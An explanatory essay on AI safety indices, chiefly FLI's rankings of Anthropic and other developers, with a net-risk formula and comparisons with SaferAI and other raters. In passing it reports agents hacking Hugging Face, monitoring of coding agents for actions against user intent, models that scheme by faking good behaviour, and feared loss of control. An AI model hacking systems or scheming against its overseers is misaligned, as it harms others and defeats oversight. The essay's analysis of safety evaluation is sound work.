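# AI safety indices and a developer's net effect on risk

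## What safety indices measure and what net effect on risk means

An AI safety index publicly rates how companies that build advanced AI systems handle the dangers of those systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, produced one such index, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July 2026, its seven graders ranked Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first among nine companies. The evidence sheet FLI produced for the graders described Anthropic as having "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race", meaning the race to build AI that far exceeds human abilities.

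Four months later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) condemned the company it had ranked first. Its chair, Max Tegmark, calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" in the pursuit of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (FLI, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Tegmark and David Krueger, one of the seven graders, also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter of November 2026 that includes the sentence "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Krueger's own grades for Anthropic are unknown because FLI keeps individual grades confidential. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, organised the letter, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, put the number of signatories at more than 1,000. They did not all sign for the same reason.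 Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists accelerationists among them, who want AI built as fast as possible and presumably do not object to Anthropic's speed.

The high grade and the condemnation are compatible because a practice index grades a company's safety practices, while the condemnation concerns its effect on total risk. A company can have the best safety practices in its industry and still leave the world facing more risk than it otherwise would. Poor practices can also matter little if a company has few users. Most of the disagreement about safety ratings concerns how well a company's grade can serve as a proxy for its effect on total risk.

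### Developers, frameworks and open weights

A frontier developer is a company whose AI systems are among the most capable at the time. FLI's working definition also includes companies that deployed such systems in the past and still invest in new ones, and it reserves a place for at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards against misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use of any model rated "High" for hacking ability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks. The other four companies in the index, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, have only signed general commitments.

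An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it or train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the published weights.

### Four things a rating can measure

Raters of AI companies draw on four sorts of evidence, and a single grade often mixes several of them.

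Commitments are statements about future conduct. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. A rater could give credit to every company that promises to comply, but until an auditor starts work, the rater can grade only the promise.

Practices are what a company already does. For example, OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software for its staff. A second model reads each agent's whole conversation history, including its written reasoning, and alerts the company to actions that may go against the user's intent or break internal rules. A rater can check whether such monitoring exists, which agents it covers and how much the company discloses about it.

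Outcome measures track what happened, whatever a company had promised or put in place beforehand. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) describes an incident in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A record of such incidents is an outcome measure.

Impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. FLI cites evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement has sped up AI development by a factor of nearly two. That figure is a measure of impact because it compares the actual pace with the pace without the speed-up. Converting it into an amount of risk would require knowing how much sooner dangerous systems arrive as a result, from Anthropic or from anyone else, and how much the lost time matters.

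Each of these may fail to lead to the next. A company may drop a commitment before it takes effect; according to FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. A monitoring system may miss the one action that does damage. And harm caused by a company's product may not increase total harm if customers would otherwise have used a rival's product that caused the same harm.

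Test results fall between a developer's practices and real-world outcomes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how models behave when researchers attack them. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, it gives a 5.7% chance that a single attempt breaks through the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with chemical weapons. This figure measures a result of the developer's work, which makes it better evidence than a policy document in that respect. But it comes from a laboratory, and how much harm follows outside depends on who attacks the model and what it could actually teach them.

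FLI's index draws on the first three sorts of evidence. Signatures on voluntary agreements count in one of its six domains. Another domain, on risk assessment, covers only tests companies have carried out. A third, called Current Harms, is meant to cover "demonstrated safety outcomes", although four of its nine indicators are benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The newest edition adds an indicator for major safety incidents. FLI acknowledges that this domain probably understates real harm, because many harms are hard to quantify or to attribute to one company. None of the index's 37 indicators measures impact, and FLI does not claim that they do. It says the index aims to assess how responsibly companies develop and deploy their systems.

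### Net effect on risk

Let R be the probability of a catastrophe from AI, from any developer's systems, over some period. A developer's net effect on risk, N, is R in the world as it is minus R in a stated alternative world. A positive N means that the developer makes the world more dangerous. It helps to split the difference into three parts:

N = O + A − S

- O (own systems) is the change in risk from the developer's own systems compared with the systems that would take their place. It is negative if the developer's systems are safer than the replacements.
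- A (acceleration) is the risk added because the developer's work brings forward the date at which anyone reaches a given level of AI capability. Less time then remains for safety research, regulation and defences.
- S (spillovers) is the risk removed because the developer's work makes other developers safer, for instance through published safety research that they adopt.

O is the term most easily misread. It compares the danger of the developer's systems with the danger of the models its customers would otherwise use, rather than measuring the developer's systems alone. If a company withdrew its models, most of its customers would move to another company's. A developer with quite dangerous systems can therefore have a negative O if the alternatives on the market are worse.

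Suppose a hypothetical company's systems carry a 3% chance of catastrophe, and the systems that would replace them carry 4%, so O is −1 percentage point. Its research speeds up the whole field, which adds 2 points of risk (A), and its published safety work removes half a point (S). Then N = −1 + 2 − 0.5 = +0.5. The company raises total risk even though its systems are safer than their replacements and it shares useful research. If A were 1 point instead of 2, N would be −0.5. In general, a developer with a negative O raises total risk exactly when A is larger than S plus the size of O. The argument that the top-graded company can do net harm depends mainly on whether any real developer meets that condition.

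A developer's work can affect both the speed and the safety of other developers. A published training method that helps rivals build stronger models belongs in A, and only the effects on their safety belong in S. S can also shrink or turn negative. One of FLI's graders judged that Anthropic's retreat from its earlier pledges had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If that is right, the retreat made other companies less careful, and the extra risk counts against S even if Anthropic's own models didn't change. An open-weight release affects all three terms, because it gives outside safety researchers a model to study, gives other developers a capability they may have lacked, and puts a system into the world whose safeguards any user can remove.

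The sum is also a simplification, because the terms are not independent. A safety technique is more useful if there is time to apply it, so a large A can reduce the value of the research in S. Anyone who puts numbers into the formula has to decide which term each such interaction belongs in, and count it only once.

### Against which alternative?

N has no value until someone names the alternative world, the counterfactual. Two kinds come up again and again.

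Anthropic's net effect on risk, N, depends on a comparison between the actual world and one in which the company does not exist. Without Anthropic, its researchers would mostly work for other developers or at universities, its investors would fund something else, and its customers would buy other models. Anthropic may therefore have reduced risk even though it has pushed capabilities forward, because someone else might have pushed them forward nearly as fast and with less care. It may also have increased risk despite being more careful than OpenAI, since its entry into the market may have made OpenAI move faster. The comparison also depends on when Anthropic is assumed to disappear. If it had never been founded, everything it has published and every reaction it has provoked would be missing, whereas if it closed tomorrow, only its future effects would be.

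In the other, the company exists but acts differently. Anthropic's changed policy on pausing is an example. The 2023 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet its own safety requirements. The 2026 version replaced this with a promise to delay as needed for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic's stated reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that strong precautions taken regardless of competitors could be counterproductive. This claim concerns a counterfactual in which Anthropic holds back and the others do not.

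FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and push for binding legislation that requires its competitors to stop as well. If that push succeeded, nobody would race ahead while Anthropic waited, so Anthropic's present conduct looks far worse compared with that outcome than with pausing alone. Anthropic and Aguirre could therefore agree on every fact about the company's models and still reach opposite verdicts. But whether legislation passes depends mostly on legislators and other companies, so Anthropic isn't responsible for much of the difference between the present situation and one with legislation. A fair comparison would count only how much Anthropic could change the odds of legislation passing.

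The right counterfactual depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to found or fund a new "safety-first" developer needs to compare the world with that company to the world without it. A board, a regulator or the publisher of an index is usually trying to change how an existing company behaves, so it needs to compare the company's conduct with the alternatives open to it. FLI's index fits this second purpose because it ends with recommendations to each company. People confuse the two comparisons when they defend a particular decision of Anthropic's by saying that the world would be worse off without Anthropic, which answers a question about the company's conduct with a claim about its existence.

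### Which terms a practice index captures

A practice index captures part of O. How risky a company's systems are depends partly on whether it tests for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test its models before release, guards against misuse and responds properly to incidents. FLI provides detailed evidence on these points. For example, it reports that no company ran human uplift trials (controlled experiments on how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm) on the flagship models in the index.

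Two ingredients of O are missing. The first is how much harm the systems could do if the safeguards failed, which depends on how capable they are and how many people use them. FLI's grading scales set the same expectations "regardless of company size or geography", so equal safeguards are meant to earn equal grades whether a model has a thousand users or hundreds of millions. FLI uses a public leaderboard of AI models to help choose which companies to grade, but capability has no indicator of its own in the grading. The second missing ingredient is the replacement. A grade against a fixed standard shows how far a company falls short of good practice, and its rivals' grades give some idea of what its customers might turn to instead, but FLI doesn't try to work out which rival would take the company's place.

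The index captures a little of S through two of its 37 indicators, which concern help to the wider field. One counts publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks, from 2023 to May 2026: 46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, 9 for Meta, 4 for Alibaba Cloud and none for the rest. The other covers mentoring, funding and access for outside researchers, such as the $7.5 million that OpenAI committed to a fund for independent alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Under this indicator, FLI also notes that the open-weight releases of the Chinese developers and Mistral give researchers deep access to the models. Both indicators measure inputs, not their effects. A count of 46 papers does not show whether another developer changed anything after reading them, and one paper whose technique the whole industry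 adopts could matter more than the other 45 together.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) index has no indicator for how far a company's work brings forward the arrival of more capable systems. The most closely related evidence concerns commitments. FLI records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and it also covers the weakened pledges to pause. The only other part of the index that could reflect this effect is the existential safety domain, which grades preparedness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. An A requires a comprehensive, evidence-based strategy, and only the description of an F mentions a company that "increases catastrophic-risk exposure". The grades above F describe the quality of a company's plans and research.

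The graders could still take racing into account, because FLI let them weigh the evidence within a domain as they saw fit. Several objected that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing towards recursive self-improvement, risking an irreversible loss of control". Both companies received a D+ for existential safety, the highest grade in that domain. The averages don't show whether the objection lowered those grades, or by how much.

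## What first place means when the absolute grades are low

Anthropic has come first in all four editions of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index but has never scored higher than a C+. FLI grades each company against a fixed standard of good practice, so Anthropic can rank above every other company FLI chose to grade and still get a low grade.

The Future of Life Institute's index began with six companies in *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The institute added DeepSeek in Summer 2025, Alibaba Cloud in Winter 2025, and Mistral in Summer 2026, when it graded nine companies. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

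| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
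| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

A company's rank can improve while its practices get worse. Between the last two editions, Alibaba Cloud rose from last of eight companies to sixth of nine, although its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87. It rose because xAI and DeepSeek fell further, and Mistral entered below it. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but its climb from sixth to fourth, which FLI lists among its main findings, would have happened even if its score had not changed.

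Anthropic led the runner-up by 0.58 points in the first edition and 0.38 in the latest. It would need another 1.34 points, about three and a half times its current lead, to reach an A.

### Small changes in score, visible changes in letter

FLI uses the US grade-point scale, on which a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0 and a D- 0.7. It appears to round down, since each of the 30 overall grades in the four editions is the highest letter whose value the company's score reaches. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter instead, 15 of the 30 grades would be one step higher, and Anthropic would have had a B- in each of the last three editions, where its scores were 0.03 to 0.06 below 2.7. Rounding down is an ordinary convention, but the often-repeated finding that no company got above a C+ depends on it.

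OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in Summer 2026 when its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. FLI's table of trends shows a downward arrow for OpenAI but not for Google DeepMind.

A change of 0.03 is too small to show that OpenAI's practices got worse. If all seven graders had scored every domain, one grader lowering one domain grade by one step would reduce the overall score by about 0.007, so roughly four such decisions would account for the drop. FLI assigned graders only to domains they knew well, so even fewer would be enough. The panel and the test had also changed since Winter 2025. Two graders had left, one had joined, and FLI had added two indicators, including one on military use.

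The domain grades changed more than the totals. Anthropic's total barely changed, but its risk assessment grade fell from B to C+ and its information sharing grade fell from A- to B+, while its other four domain grades each rose one step. Its existential safety grade rose from D to D+ in the same edition that recorded that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause.

The text of the Summer 2026 report disagrees with FLI's tables on two grades. One passage gives OpenAI a C+ for its score of 2.28, but the tables give it a C. The summary says that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety, which suggests that at least one company received that grade, but the highest grade in the tables is a D+. The tables are more reliable here, because a C+ requires a score of 2.3 and no company's row shows a C- in existential safety.

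### Leading with a D+ in existential safety

These are the leading three companies' grades in Summer 2026:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
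| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so strong disclosure can make up for a weak plan to control advanced AI. FLI's tables give only letter grades for the domains. If FLI rounds them down as well, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing means a score between 3.3 and 3.7, and its D+ for existential safety means one between 1.3 and 1.7. Dividing by six, we find that information sharing would have contributed 0.55 to 0.62 points to Anthropic's overall score, and existential safety 0.22 to 0.28.

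If the graders had given Anthropic zero for existential safety and changed nothing else, its overall score would have dropped to between 2.38 and 2.44, which is still a C+ and ahead of OpenAI.

Even the D+ had little to do with safety planning. FLI reports that the graders found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three leaders, and that they scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

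Anthropic would still rank first if the index counted only existential safety, but by less than 0.4 points. The published grades in that domain show Anthropic and OpenAI tied at D+ and Google DeepMind third with a D. However, FLI says that Anthropic leads five of the six domains and that OpenAI leads the other, risk assessment, where all three companies have a C+. FLI must therefore be comparing unrounded scores.

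Leaving out information sharing doesn't change the order either. Multiplying Anthropic's overall score by six gives 15.96, the sum of its domain scores. Subtracting 3.3 to 3.7 for information sharing and dividing by five leaves an average of 2.45 to 2.53. The same calculation gives 2.14 to 2.20 for OpenAI and 1.81 to 1.87 for Google DeepMind. Averaging the five remaining letter grades instead gives 2.40, 1.98 and 1.80, respectively. Disclosure probably still helps Anthropic in the other domains, since the graders rely mainly on public evidence. FLI acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

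If each company's overall grade were its worst domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The leaders would keep their order, but the grades would be much lower. This rule suits dangers where one failure is enough to cause serious harm. If a company loses control of a system, its published whistleblowing policy does not undo the damage. FLI instead averages the domain grades, which gives a company some credit for improving in any domain. That is reasonable for an index of responsible conduct, but it makes the overall grade a poor guide to how well a company is prepared for the worst case.

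### Winner, or nobody passes

FLI has presented its results both as a ranking and as evidence that companies' safety measures fall short. The headline of its press release for the first edition cited "significant gaps" in those measures and did not name a winner (Hardin, 2024, *AI Safety Index Released*). The three later reports all begin their key findings with the leaders. On the Summer 2025 web page, FLI announces that Anthropic has the best overall grade, and further down it quotes one of its graders, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying of the companies that "none are doing enough". Max Tegmark appears on the page twice, once in a video about a "race to the top" among AI companies and once to argue that self-regulation "simply isn't working".

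The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses the ranking and the low grades for different purposes. In its two-page summary of the latest edition, FLI says it wants to make safety practices "visible and comparable" to put pressure on companies' reputations, which requires a ranking. Its argument for binding law relies on the low grades.

Journalists have split in the same way. FLI's list of coverage of the first edition includes a TIME article headed "Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?" and an IEEE Spectrum article headed "Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety". TIME did add that Anthropic's C left room for improvement even among the industry's "safest players".

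By December 2025, the low grades were getting more of the attention. Reuters' *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) did not name a winner in its headline, and Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) focused on the Ds and Fs for existential safety. In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that no company ranked above a C+ but did not say who came first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) said in one sentence that Anthropic ranked first but received "only a C+". The headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* also gave both facts. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) put the industry's failure in the headline and Anthropic's first place in the summary.

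No company received an overall F in Winter 2025, and six of the nine avoided one in Summer 2026, so "nobody passes" is a loose description of the overall grades. It fits the existential safety grades much better, since five of eight companies received an F in Winter 2025 and six of nine did in Summer 2026.

Some coverage also treated the grades as a ranking of overall harm, which FLI had not measured. The Independent ran the headline *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study* (2025), but a low overall grade mostly reflects missing policies, tests and disclosures. In the edition it covered, Alibaba Cloud came last overall with a D+ for current harms, although xAI got an F in that domain and came fourth overall.

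In *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) took the ranking to mean that independent experts consider Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world". He contrasted this with a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he does not know how the military used the system. The graders criticised the company's "questionable military engagements" but still gave it the highest grade for current harms, a domain that also covers safety benchmarks, privacy and the watermarking of AI output. Krishan describes a contradiction between the strike and the word "safest", but that word is his own reading of a first place with a C+.

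### What a customer, an employee or a legislator can infer

The rank is useful to a business choosing a supplier, because it has to pick from the models on offer. The business can infer that Anthropic's safety practices, as far as outsiders can see them, are better than those of the other eight companies, but not that Claude is safe for a particular job. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores do not certify how individual models perform, and recommends using the index to judge a vendor's governance rather than its products. For a customer who cares mainly about product behaviour, the grades for current harms are more relevant. Meta, fourth overall, has a D- in that category, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each have a C-. One of FLI's graders objected to companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the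 largest risks.

Investors can also be tempted to read "first" as "safe". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the MisAnthropic Statement as a challenge to Anthropic's safety branding the day before a share sale that, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, raised more than $81 billion. Ranking first in the index does not answer that challenge.

For someone with job offers from several developers, the governance details are more useful than the overall grade. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and even the leaders score at or near zero on what happens after an employee reports a concern, such as the standards for investigating it. The rank is little help to someone deciding whether to work for a frontier developer at all. The D+ for existential safety is more relevant, since it is a reason not to assume that the company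 has a worked-out plan for controlling the systems it hopes to build. Neither the rank nor the grade shows whether taking the job would raise or lower total risk.

A legislator writing rules for the whole industry needs the absolute grades. Anthropic's first place is no reason to exempt it from a safety law. It also doesn't show that voluntary measures are enough, and the low grades are evidence that they aren't, if the legislator accepts the graders' standard. Axios points out that FLI has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders have serious concerns about advanced AI. A more lenient panel might well have given Anthropic a B, but it would probably have left the order much the same, so this objection weakens the claim that "nobody passes" more than it weakens the ranking. Mistral did challenge the ranking, telling Axios that the index penalises open-weight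 developers, whose customers can build in their own safety controls.

The comparison with outside standards is less open to the objection that the panel graded harshly. In Winter 2025 FLI found that companies fell short of basic requirements, including independent oversight and measurable risk thresholds, in emerging standards such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A legislator can check those gaps against the code without relying on FLI's letter grades. Tegmark goes further. He told Kulp that he wants "an FDA for AI", modelled on the US drug regulator, which would make companies convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. The index supports his premise that current practice is inadequate, but it contains no evidence on whether a licensing system would fix it.

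## Other ratings of AI developers and how far they agree

Like FLI, most other raters of AI developers put Anthropic first and xAI at or near the bottom, but the raters disagree about the companies in between. Their agreement on first place is weak evidence that Anthropic deserves it, because they share criteria and read the same company documents. None of the raters measures how much a developer speeds up the field.

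### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, grades what companies promise in their safety frameworks. Its July 2025 ratings used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Scores range from 0%, when a framework doesn't mention a principle, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Its founder, Siméon Campos, said Google DeepMind scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments. FLI dates SaferAI's most recent update to July 2026.

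A larger SaferAI study covers the twelve companies that published frameworks after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted dimensions:

- risk identification: how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet
- risk analysis: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit
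- risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they work
- risk governance: who decides, who can object and who audits

Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first again with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, although SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI finished its assessment before Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, so the 34% is for the earlier policy.

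SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Combining the highest score any of the twelve had earned on each criterion, using the usual weights, gave 54%, three times the median score of 18%.

| Dimension | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
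| Risk analysis | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Most companies could therefore improve their frameworks a lot without inventing anything. This is clearest for governance, where AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines have long had. Risk analysis looks harder to improve. Even a company that copied everyone's best work would score only 39%, possibly because nobody has yet found a good way to set and measure an acceptable level of risk from advanced AI.

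A framework that scored 54% might still not make anyone much safer, because SaferAI rates the document without checking whether the company keeps its promises or whether the promised processes are any good. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits), although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the leading five. Such companies may make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

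### A scorecard, two pledge trackers, a transparency index and a model test

For AI Lab Watch, one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored what companies do to prevent extreme risks. It has seven weighted categories, and the heaviest are risk assessment (27%), preparation for models that scheme (21%), and help for safety research across the industry (14%). A model schemes when it fakes good behaviour to gain power. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Anthropic scored 68% for helping safety research, which supplied about 9.5 of its 27 points. No company scored more than 8% for preparing for scheming.

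When he relaunched the site, Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025. The last version differs little from July's. For example, OpenAI's score for preventing misuse rose from 5% to 9%, and Google DeepMind's score for helping safety research fell from 56% to 52%.

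Two other projects check companies against their own pledges. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which follows the sixteen companies that promised at the Seoul summit to adopt policies with red lines for dangerous models. In February 2025 the group found that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored companies on eight pledges made in 2023, using what each had disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 52% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights.

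Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower scope. It measures how much developers disclose about their foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41.

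Part of that fall may be because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and required more detail for some of them. But companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

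The Center for AI Safety tests models rather than grading companies. Its dashboard's Risk Index averages six tests of dangerous behaviour into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the dashboard's capability rankings but came ninth on risk. The tests do not cover how either company is governed, including who can stop a release.

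### How closely the rankings match

Five companies appear in all the company ratings below. SaferAI put them in the same order in July 2025 and in its twelve-company study.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 | FLI, Summer 2025 | FLI, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
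| Meta | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns the match between two rankings into one number, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n companies without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Anthropic and OpenAI each have the same rank in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings as in FLI's Summer 2025 index, so d is 0 for both. Meta's ranks differ by 2, and Google DeepMind's and xAI's differ by 1 each. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

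This correlation is weak evidence of agreement because it covers only five companies. Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 14 of those would match FLI's order at least this well, so random rankings would agree this closely about 12% of the time. The match also comes entirely from the top two places. Among the other three companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the correlation is −0.5. Small differences in score can also change the result a lot. Three more points from SaferAI in July 2025 would have put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta and raised the correlation to 0.90.

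Replacing FLI's Summer 2025 order with its Summer 2026 order also gives 0.90. Agreement improves because xAI fell below Meta in FLI's index; SaferAI's order is the same as before. The comparison is imperfect for 2026 because FLI graded newer versions of several frameworks than SaferAI did.

AI Lab Watch's ranking correlates with FLI's Summer 2025 ranking at 0.80 and with SaferAI's at 0.70. The Transparency Index ranks the five companies in the same order as AI Lab Watch. In December 2025, the Transparency Index and FLI's Winter edition had seven companies in common, and their rankings of those seven correlate at 0.71. xAI accounts for more than half of the mismatch because it ranked fourth of the seven in FLI's index and last in the Transparency Index.

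Some of these disagreements arise mainly because the raters measure different things, so two conflicting ratings can both be right. SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments to model how harm could happen and to monitor models after release. AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind far ahead because it also counts research and testing. Raters of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance disagree partly for the same reason.

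### Why agreement is weak confirmation

The teams that put Anthropic first did not work separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence for that result than if each had gathered its own evidence. For its safety frameworks domain, FLI uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, although FLI's own graders decide the scores. FLI's count of safety papers starts from AI Lab Watch's list and adds newer papers and companies that the list left out. The Center for AI Safety's benchmarks are one of FLI's nine indicators for current harms.

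The direct borrowing affects a minority of FLI's overall score. The safety frameworks domain makes up a sixth of the score. Adding the paper count and the benchmarks would bring the borrowed share to a little under a quarter if graders weighted every indicator in a domain equally, which FLI does not require.

The larger problem is that FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch all depend mainly on what companies publish. FLI says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If a company published a detailed policy and then quietly ignored it, SaferAI would still give it credit, and FLI and AI Lab Watch probably would too, so all three good scores would rest on a policy the company doesn't follow. The raters also have similar ideas about good practice. A company that writes a lot about its safety work, in firm language, will tend to do well with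 all of them, whether or not its work is better than that of a company that writes little.

The agreement between ratings makes it unlikely that Anthropic's first place is a quirk of FLI's panel, since SaferAI and Stein-Perlman also ranked it first using their own scores and different weights. SaferAI's evidence does not determine FLI's grades either, because FLI's graders put Google DeepMind above Meta in the Summer 2026 safety frameworks domain, the reverse of SaferAI's order.

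The dashboard is more independent evidence, because the Center for AI Safety runs the tests itself. Claude's lead there supports the view that Anthropic's models behaved relatively well in late 2025, but it doesn't confirm anything about Anthropic's governance or its plans for more powerful systems. OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' study, which shows that Anthropic's lead depends on which promises a rater checks.

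### Whether any of the ratings counts acceleration

AI Lab Watch comes closest to rating companies on whether they speed up AI development. In its category for sharing information about risk, it asks companies to be open about incidents, risks and capabilities, "but not share some capabilities research". Withholding such research is one way to avoid speeding up development.

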